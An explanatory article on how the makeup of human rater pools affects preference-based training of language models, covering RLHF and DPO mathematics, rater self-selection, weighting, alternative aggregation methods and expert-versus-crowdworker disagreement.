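# How the choice of who gives feedback shapes the values AI systems learn

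## From people's ratings to a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any text, but it imitates its sources, good and bad. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers train it further, and much of this training has relied on human judgment. People compare the model's replies to a prompt and record which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind.

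The people who compare replies are called raters, and the raters behind one dataset form its rater pool. A developer can recruit specialists such as doctors and lawyers, or pay crowdworkers, who take tasks through an online platform and need no special training. It can accept whoever volunteers or draw a sample that matches some population, and it can recruit in one country or several. These choices may not make much difference to the finished model, since two very different pools might choose the same reply nearly every time, and training might reduce the effect of the differences that remain.

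### One preference pair, from prompt to changed behaviour

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give an example of how raters' values affect which reply they choose. A user says they feel tired and have trouble concentrating, and asks why. One reply assures the user that they are certainly healthy and need only relax and sleep. Another tells them to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. A rater who cares most about keeping patients calm will probably pick the first reply, while one who thinks medical questions belong with doctors will pick the second.

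The prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice make up one preference pair. It leaves out the rater's reasons and usually the strength of the preference. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had early raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but used only which reply they preferred in training. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the other reply shown, and might choose either of the two health replies on that basis.

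The classic next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number predicting how highly raters would score the reply. The developer adjusts it until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula converts the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The developer can then use a few tens of thousands of judgments to estimate how raters would judge any reply. If raters consistently choose soothing answers to health questions, the reward model will learn to score soothing answers highly, including answers about symptoms that no rater saw.

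The next step gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The language model produces replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them without human review, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model's behaviour from moving too far from where it started, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on.

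Training a good reward model is difficult, and, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a poor one can badly distort the training that follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger correction where the model currently has the two in the wrong order. In the paper's tests, on models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Both methods learn from the same kind of preference pairs, so the choice of raters enters both at the same point.

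The best-documented case of the whole process is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 shortly before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine replies per prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. Raters preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, an untuned model more than a hundred times its size.

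Some side effects also seem to come from the raters. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that their own instructions had caused this. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have favoured replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

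### Who rated InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It screened candidates by checking how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how often they ranked replies as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% on both. It also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many demographic groups but could not legally hire by group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers described their final selection as subjective.

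Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. The group was mostly English-speaking, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it did not represent the people who would use the model.

Two raters from the screened team chose the same reply 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so for about a quarter of the pairs, a different rater would have picked the other reply. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, whom it did not screen and whose judgments it did not use in training. They agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to have increased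 agreement among raters.

Disagreement over single pairs can still average out over a dataset, and there are signs that it did. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters whose choices they were trained on. This is some evidence that exchanging one rater for another changes little. But the same two vendors supplied all the raters, so the test cannot show what effect a very different pool would have.

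The number of people giving feedback can also mislead, because some may contribute far more than others. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, five of the 56 contractors who supplied the data provided about half of it. The tastes of those five could have mattered more than the nationality of the other 51.

### Who rates now

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all of those that used feedback to steer large language models had relied on crowdworkers. Developers have since moved towards specialists. The clearest public case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025, it laid off at least 500 people from the team behind its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider. The company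 told staff that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". It also announced that it would make its specialist team ten times larger and was hiring in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* describes the team's work as categorising and explaining raw data, so it is unclear how many of the 500 were raters in the strict sense. In the first months of 2026, xAI recruited specialists including accountants, scientists and comedians, then paused the hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team still had hundreds of experts that June.

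Other developers mostly get their specialists through intermediaries. One of the largest is Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a writer who goes by Katya describes two of its projects. On the first, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Nobody on that project told her whose model she was training. On the second, she assessed a chatbot's conversations with real users and judged, among other things, whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English.

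Her account shows that the old picture of a rater has changed in two ways. Specialists now often write the standard for a good reply as well as choosing between two replies, so one person's view of good work can govern many later judgments. Specialists' expertise may also have little to do with the task. A professional writer, for example, has no particular authority on what tone suits a language learner in Vietnam.

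These pools are also self-selected, since they contain only people who answered the advertisement. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this on the side, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work. A doctor with a full practice is presumably harder to recruit than one between jobs, so a certificate does not guarantee that a rater is typical of the profession. Whether the two doctors would rate differently is a separate question.

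Not all ratings come from paid people. Some products show users two replies and ask which they prefer, or offer a thumbs-up button, though companies differ in whether they train on the answers or only use them to compare models. Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that rate replies in place of a person, often by applying a written list of principles. Some feedback that developers record as human may also come from a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's suppliers reportedly dismissed several contractors who had used AI tools while reviewing ChatGPT prompts (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026).

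Nobody outside the companies knows how much preference data comes from people and how much from AI. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Almost everything in it about raters dated from 2022 and 2023. For recent models he found no information on who the raters were, and for some he found no statement that human ratings were used at all. Meta and Alibaba acknowledged that models had generated most of their training data. Lambert also writes that the balance is unknown for the latest models.

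He does describe how developers buy people's ratings. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to throw out much of the early material. Ratings work best when they are of replies from the current family of models, so old datasets lose value and developers have to buy more. Meta collected the ratings for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Developers therefore choose a rater pool repeatedly, and they choose among the raters again whenever they discard poor data.

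### What raters are there for

Whether a lopsided pool of raters is a problem depends on why the developer asks for their ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. Coyne's example is tone, such as whether the model should sound excited or neutral. No fact settles this, and he thinks a company is entitled to choose its product's voice. The right raters are then those who best reproduce the company's taste. It does not matter if they are all alike, the designers can overrule them freely, and dropping a rater who keeps disagreeing is ordinary quality control.

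Ratings used as evidence are different, because the raters know something the designers do not. If a model states the dosage of a medicine, a pharmacist's rating counts because the pharmacist is likely to be right. Replacing pharmacists with a representative sample of the public would make the pool fairer in one sense, but the ratings would be less accurate. Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, as when a developer wants to know whether people find it offensive for a model to repeat the crude words of a popular song. A representative sample is better for this purpose, and raters from a single country mostly provide evidence about that country.

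Authority is the most demanding role for raters. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but he thinks the public should decide whether a model takes a stance on it or declines to answer, and that this decision should bind the developer. Raters in this role count because of whom they represent, so the developer must choose them at random or make them representative of the population, and must agree in advance to accept what they decide. If it removes raters who disagree with its researchers, the rest no longer represent the population, which was the only basis of their authority.

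Paid contractors may never hold authority of this kind, though Coyne notes that organisations do sometimes set up bodies that can overrule them, as governments do with independent agencies. But a statute usually backs such an agency, whereas a developer that writes the instructions, filters the data and can retrain the model next month has given up very little control. Coyne's two clear examples of authority are research proposals, and Chalkidis found no major developer that had put such participatory schemes into regular use.

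In practice, the roles get mixed. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. But OpenAI also asked raters which cultural groups they could speak about. That question only makes sense if raters know things the researchers do not. A single prompt can also mix the roles. A doctor is the right person to judge which illnesses could explain the tired user's symptoms, while how bluntly to mention a brain tumour is closer to a matter of house style. A single overall choice between two replies combines these judgements, so Coyne would have developers collect a separate rating for each, from a suitable pool of raters.

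### Instructions and the room they leave

A rater's own values affect the data only where the developer's instructions leave room for them. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater whose values stayed the same could therefore correctly prefer one reply under the first instructions and the other under the second.

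The evaluation guidelines required raters to favour the more truthful and less harmful reply unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly worse on truth and harm, and outside high-stakes areas such as medical advice. In the tired user's case, the promise of perfect health is unfounded and could do harm, and the exception doesn't apply because the subject is medical. A rater who follows the guidelines therefore has to lean towards the reply that suggests seeing a doctor, whatever they think about frightening people.

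In Anthropic's early work, by contrast, researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter the workers by agreement. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for looser checks. Changing who gives the ratings would probably matter more under instructions like these than under OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions needed more study.

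Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much freedom raters have to choose between replies, which they call discretion. They took 21 principles, such as respecting human rights and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o judge, for each preference pair and each principle, which reply fitted better or whether neither did. When all the principles that apply favour the same reply, a rater who follows them has no discretion. When they conflict, the rater decides which takes priority. When none applies, the rater can choose either reply. Conflicts made up 15 to 20% of the pairs in two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University.

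More surprisingly, raters in Anthropic's data went against the principles in 28.9% of cases where the principles did not conflict. In the Peking data the figure was between 14 and 20%, depending on whether raters were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters had never seen these 21 principles and GPT-4o judged what the principles required. Two other capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, also departed from GPT-4o's unanimous verdicts on Anthropic's data, in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases. Some of the raters' apparent arbitrariness therefore probably comes from GPT-4o's own reading of the principles. Still, the raters' higher rate of 28.9% suggests that they were often following something other than the listed principles, or nothing in particular.

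In the same study, Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often raters sided with them in conflicts, did the same for models, and counted how many pairs of principles came out in a different order. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data differed from the raters on about 14% and 20% of these pairs. The two language models that they then trained with such reward models differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training. By this measure, the reward models had learned the raters' priorities, but training with such models had not brought the language models closer to them. But these were small models, and the researchers asked them to choose between replies instead of examining what they wrote, so the training may have changed how they answer users without changing which replies they choose.

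## What the mathematics predicts when the pool of raters changes

The formula that turns raters' choices into scores also gives a rough prediction of what happens when a developer hires different raters. The prediction is simple arithmetic for one pair of replies and two groups of raters, but it becomes more complicated when it has to account for training, longer lists of replies and volunteers.

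### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every reply has a score, and the probability that a rater chooses reply X over reply Y is

P(X over Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

where r(X) and r(Y) are the two scores and e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap, the rater chooses X half the time. With a gap of 1 it is 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. The formula also works backwards. If raters choose X with probability p, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Training a reward model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

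The reward model gets no information about who made which choice, so if the pool contains groups with different tastes, training fits their combined rate of choosing X. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the ratings.

Suppose raters in group 1 choose reply X over reply Y 70% of the time, and raters in group 2 choose it 40% of the time. If each group supplies half the ratings, X wins 55% of comparisons and scores higher by 0.20. If group 1 supplies only a fifth, X wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, and Y scores higher. This is a winner reversal, in which changing the mix of raters changes which reply scores higher, although no rater has changed their mind.

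### When a change of pool reverses the winner

When one group's share of the ratings changes, the pooled rate moves by the change in share times the difference between the groups' rates. The winner flips only if that product exceeds the margin, the distance between the original pooled rate and 50%. In the example, group 1's share fell by 0.3 and the groups' rates differed by 30 points, so the pooled rate moved by 9 points, more than the margin of 5. If group 1's share had fallen only from a half to two fifths, the rate would have moved by 3 points and X would still have won, because the break-even share is one third.

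Changing the mix of groups can reverse which option wins only if the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. Even then, a reversal is unlikely unless the pair is close or the pool changes a lot. If the groups chose X 58% and 52% of the time, for example, X would win in any mixture of them. How often real groups of raters fall on opposite sides has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula. A group's share of the pool is its share of the ratings, so the five contractors who supplied half of WebGPT's data count as half the pool.

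Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of changing each group's share of the pool by having GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group was twice as large as the second, accuracy for the smaller group dropped to 49%, about the same as guessing. At ten to one it was 42%. Most of the drop had already happened at two to one, which fits the arithmetic, because once the larger group decides most disputed pairs, making it even larger changes few results. But simulated groups hold their assigned tastes more consistently than people do, so real pools should show a weaker effect.

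Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found a comparable result with human ratings in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In Anthropic's public dataset, raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness ratings. The combined model did so 25% of the time, close to the midpoint. The two sets of ratings differed in the instructions raters received, but a difference between people affects the reward model in the same way.

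### How training enlarges the difference

When the developer then trains the language model, the quantity to maximise, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is

average score − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where both averages are over the replies the model now gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a sliver of probability from Y to X can no longer raise the total. This requires that score − β × log(new probability / old probability) be the same for both replies. Rearranging gives

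new odds of X against Y = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, e raised to the score gap is the odds that raters choose X. So the new odds are the old odds times the raters' odds to the power 1/β.

Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1 in their DPO experiments, which makes the power, 1/β, equal to 10. If raters choose X 55% of the time, their odds are 1.222, and the tenth power is about 7.4. A model that started with equal odds would then give X 88% of the time, considering only these two replies. If raters choose X 46% of the time, their odds are 0.852, the tenth power is about 0.2, and the model gives X 17% of the time. A 9-point difference between the pools becomes a 71-point difference between the models. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so skipping the reward model does not avoid this amplification.

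| Group 1's share of ratings | Raters choose X | Model gives X, β = 0.5 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 | Model gives X, β = 0.1, if X started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 55% | 60% | 88% | 7% |
| One third | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| One fifth | 46% | 42% | 17% | 0.2% |

A stronger penalty makes the effect much smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5 for summarising text, and at that setting the two models differ by 18 points. With no penalty, a 51% majority of raters would make the ideal model give X every time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where training almost erases a minority's preference.

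Enlarging the majority's preference is sometimes welcome. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model to repeat it half the time. If 55% of pharmacists choose the reply with the correct dose, a model that gives it 88% of the time is an improvement. Enlarging the majority is harder to defend when the raters are meant to represent a public that is nearly evenly split.

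The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the starting model. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, and found that it usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect length is part of the reason, since each added word lowers a reply's probability. If X starts at 1%, it ends at 7% with one pool and 0.2% with the other, and most users would never notice that the raters had changed.

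Real training also differs from the derivation in several ways. The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities for each prompt can be set independently, while real training adjusts one set of parameters for all prompts at once. The reward model rarely has many judgments of the same pair, so it has to estimate the 55% from similar pairs, and the same exponent of 10 magnifies any error in that estimate. Developers also stop training early. Xiao and colleagues think, based on public information, that OpenAI does this, and they note that stopping early reduces the enlargement without removing it, because training still moves toward the same solution. The figures of 88% and 17% are best read as where training would end up without these limitations.

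### More than two replies

A reward model scores all possible replies to a prompt on one scale, even when raters disagree about them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if there is unlimited data and raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the reward model ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

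In an example with three replies, a share s of the raters ranks A over B over C, and the rest rank B over C over A. A share s prefers A to B, and the same share prefers A to C, so A's total is 2s. A share 1 − s prefers B to A, and everyone prefers B to C, so B's total is 2 − s. The reward model therefore ranks A first only if 2s is greater than 2 − s, which means s must exceed two thirds. If 60% of raters put A first, A would win a majority vote against either rival, but the reward model scores B higher because A's supporters place it one step above B, while the other raters place it two steps below.

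This means that changing the raters can change which option scores highest even when the majority winner stays the same. If A's supporters fall from 70% of the pool to 60%, A keeps a clear majority but loses the top score. The earlier condition still holds, with Borda counts in place of percentages.

The result also depends on which replies the raters compare. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied the effect of near-duplicate replies in a dataset. Adding a reworded copy of C to the example gives B another unanimous win, so A now needs support from three quarters of the raters. With 70% support for A, the winner would change from A to B even though the raters and their opinions stayed the same. In a test on a single prompt, with language models as the raters, near-duplicates changed the scores from standard training much more than those from a method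 that gives less weight to replies similar to others. A fair comparison of two rater pools therefore has to use the same replies for both.

Raters can also exploit the rule. In the 60% case, A's supporters could falsely report that they prefer C to B. B would then lose most of its comparisons with C, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences in general. A volunteer who cares how a chatbot talks about abortion might do so, though a contractor paid by the task has little reason to.

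Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families, and 80% find it mildly annoying to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. If the other 20% need that information to afford college, the chatbot still learns from the pooled ratings to leave it out. The researchers also proved that when strength of feeling counts, no amount of comparison data can reliably identify the reply that is best on average. But they caution that always following the strongest feelings could be dangerous, because it would mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

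Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who cares more chooses more consistently, so one rater's choices show how strongly they prefer a reply, but pooled choices don't show the average strength of preference across raters. Two raters who choose reply X over reply Y 70% and 40% of the time produce a pooled rate of 55%, and so do two raters at 99% and 11%. The average score gap is 0.22 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, even though the pooled data are identical. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can recover the average in every such case, even with only two raters and two replies.

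Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if disagreement is just random noise, of the same kind for every reply, the reward model ranks replies correctly by their average value. A pool of careless raters may therefore need to provide more data, without pointing the model in the wrong direction. Wrong rankings come from disagreement that consistently favours some replies over others.

### Why a million volunteers can be worth 400 people

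So far the developer has set each group's share. In a self-selected pool, the volunteers set it by turning up or staying away. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. He was writing about surveys and elections, but the formula applies to any average, including the share of people who prefer reply X:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

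Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the spread of opinion (0.5 when the population is evenly split), and ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion.

Suppose a population of 100 million is evenly split between X and Y. One million people volunteer, so f is 0.01, and ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically be off by the same amount, so by this measure the million volunteers are no more informative.

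A correlation of 0.005 here means that 1.05% of the people who prefer X take part, compared with 0.95% of those who prefer Y. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes X's supporters about a tenth more likely to volunteer. Ten million volunteers with the same relative imbalance would still give an estimate that is 2.5 points off, though it would look more certain. If a developer trained on the million volunteers' ratings with a β of 0.1, the ideal model would give X 73% of the time on a question where the public is tied.

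Meng's figure of 0.005 comes from comparing a large survey with the actual vote in the 2016 US presidential election. Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

For small pools, chance matters more than this kind of bias. A team of 40 raters drawn at random would typically be off by about 8 percentage points on an evenly split question. Self-selection as weak as Meng's would hardly matter for a team the size of InstructGPT's, unless the developer hired thousands more people with the same selection bias.

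Self-selection can also be far stronger than in Meng's election example. In 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 answers a week on whether US adults had had a COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that by May it overestimated the true figure by 17 percentage points. In April, a random sample of 10 people would have been more accurate on average. A survey of about 1,000 people from a carefully recruited panel stayed close to the official count. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with about 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average and a designed survey of 2,700 by 14%. Users who click a thumbs-up button may be just as unrepresentative of all users.

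### What weighting can repair

A developer who knows that a pool is lopsided can correct for it by weighting the ratings. The standard weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If group 1 is half the population but a fifth of the pool, each of its ratings counts 2.5 times, and each rating from group 2 counts 0.625 times. This brings the pooled rate for X from 46% back to 55%. In training, the developer multiplies each preference pair's influence on the reward model by the rater's weight. Researchers have also derived such weights from sortition, the choice of a panel by lottery subject to quotas.

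Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now account for much of the result. With these weights, 100 raters give an estimate about as stable as 64 unweighted raters would. The loss of precision was much larger in the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey of about 75,000 respondents, where weighting increased the variance of the estimates more than fourfold.

Weighting also requires that the members of a group who take part resemble those who don't. Suppose group 1 as a whole chooses X 70% of the time, but its members who sign up for rating work choose it only 60% of the time. Weighting then gives 50%, a tie, when the true figure is 55%. Nobody can detect this error from the raters' answers alone. If a group has no raters, weighting can't represent it at all, because there are no answers to weight.

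The vaccine surveys show that weighting can reduce error without eliminating it. The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so weighting by education would have removed some of the error. But the Household Pulse survey did weight by both education and race, and its estimate of vaccination was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation was part of the remaining problem. A developer who balances raters by age, gender and country could miss a similar factor, such as how much they like chatbots.

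It is also hard to check how taking part relates to opinion, because the pool's own data covers only people who took part. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election results were available, and Bradley and colleagues had the government's vaccination records. Most preference pairs have no such record of what the public thinks, but a developer could create one by putting some of the same pairs to a small random sample. Meng's advice on combining sources suggests that such a sample deserves far more weight than its size implies.

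### Replacing the average

Other proposals change the aggregation rule, the method that turns many people's judgments into one result. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group and then train the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest. They don't need to know the groups in advance, because an algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

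The first test used film reviews, with 80% of the simulated ratings favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short text. This was an easy test because the majority did not care about length, so the same text could satisfy both groups.

A larger test used two groups of raters with conflicting tastes on three datasets. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the replies. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the ordinary method's replies beat the untuned model's 45 to 46% of the time by the smaller group's standards. MaxMin-RLHF raised this to 56 to 60% without making results worse for the larger group. But the ordinary method reached 52 to 54% when the groups were equal in size. Balancing the pool therefore achieved about half of the improvement on one dataset and at least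 70% on the other two, with no new algorithm. The test used only 50 prompts, so the remaining differences may be partly chance.

MaxMin-RLHF also depends on recruitment more than its goal suggests. It attends to the worst-off group however small that group is, but its reward model still needs enough ratings from a group to learn its preferences. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the ratings before its results came near the majority's. Their method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings, and uses each group's ratings only for what is distinctive about it. This improved win rates by up to 20%, especially when the minority was small. Protecting the worst-off group still takes extra data, and the researchers estimate that halving the difference between groups, which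 makes them harder to tell apart, can multiply the amount needed by 16.

*MPO* (2025) criticizes the practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and proposes a way to combine preferences after training that takes less computation. Xiao and colleagues keep the pooled average but change the penalty, so that a 55% preference among raters becomes a 55% preference in the model. The first version of their method severely degraded the text quality of one small model. A revised version, which applies the new penalty only to replies that the starting model finds plausible, brought the models' preferences 29 to 41% closer to those of the reward model than ordinary RLHF did.

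Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model produce a range of scores for each reply, which is wide where raters disagree. A developer can then favour replies whose lowest plausible score is acceptable. On the prompts designed to trick chatbots, this reduced how often the model preferred the harmful reply from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness ratings fell from 68% to 66%.

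Methods that protect the worst-off group also need a way to identify it, and ratings alone are not enough, because adding the same number to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the form scores can take. The developer therefore still has to decide how to compare the groups, and has to recruit enough people from each.

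## Experts and crowdworkers judging the same replies

The most direct evidence on how often experts and crowdworkers prefer opposite replies comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale that allowed ties. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups' judgments.

MultiPref's creators recruited both experts and crowdworkers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and used their education to decide who was an expert, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the criterion as a graduate degree in the relevant field. The comparison is therefore between online workers with and without such a degree, and practising specialists might differ more from the crowd.

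Jha first kept only the pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. That left 2,885 pairs, or 27.6% of the dataset. The experts and crowdworkers reached different verdicts on 23.6% of the 2,885 pairs, usually because one group named a winner and the other called a tie. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because raters probably agree more on easy pairs. But the rate depends heavily on how one counts a group whose two members disagree. If a divided group counts as a tie, the same 265 or so reversals make up only 2.5% of the whole dataset. If a group divided between the two replies counts as a vote for the first one, 29.8% of all pairs reverse. Many of those reversals come from the rule, since a one-to-one split has no winner.

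For MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged the same replies. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, their verdicts differed 30.5% of the time and were opposite 8.5% of the time. Both groups were specialists, but they gave opposite verdicts about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

### How often two panels from one pool would disagree

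The two experts who judged the same MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so two panels of experts would sometimes reach opposite verdicts too. Measuring how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise would require subtracting the rate of opposite verdicts between two panels drawn from the same pool. Jha doesn't report that rate, and it can't be calculated directly from MultiPref, which has only two raters of each kind per pair.

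A rough calculation suggests it could be large. Suppose everyone belongs to one pool, and on each pair a rater picks the more popular reply 66% of the time, the other reply 17% and a tie 17%. Two raters then disagree about as often as MultiPref's experts did. Two unanimous panels from this pool would name opposite winners on 10% of pairs, slightly more than Jha found between experts and crowdworkers. The rate is lower if some pairs are much easier than others, as the last row of the table shows.

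| | Two raters disagree | Both panels unanimous | Verdicts differ | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, experts against crowdworkers | 50% (experts) | 28% | 24% | 9% |
| One pool, all pairs equally hard | 51% | 24% | 21% | 10% |
| One pool, everyone agrees on a quarter of pairs and guesses on the rest | 50% | 33% | 17% | 6% |

The difference between experts and crowdworkers could explain none of the reversals or a good part of them, depending on the assumptions. MultiPref allows a simpler test, which is to check whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other. Without that comparison, the 9.2% is mostly evidence that two raters per pool are too few to tell which reply a pool prefers.

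### Why the ranking of models did not move

Jha also ranked the six models by how often their replies won, once using the experts' verdicts and once using the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were for the six models in MT-Bench. A ranking averages over thousands of pairs, so disagreements between the two groups that help a model on some prompts tend to cancel those that hurt it on others.

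The models' order might still have changed. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved their win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and typically changed the gap between two models by 2.6 points. One gap in the ranking was 11.1 points, far too wide to close, but three were between 2.5 and 2.9 points and one was only 0.8. Jha estimated a 38% chance that the two models separated by 0.8 points would swap places, and a 28% chance that at least one model would move.

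With more models in the same range, the gaps between them shrink. The estimated chance that changing the pool changes at least one model's rank is 86% with ten models and above 99.9% with twenty. These estimates assume even spacing, but models in real rankings are often bunched closer together.

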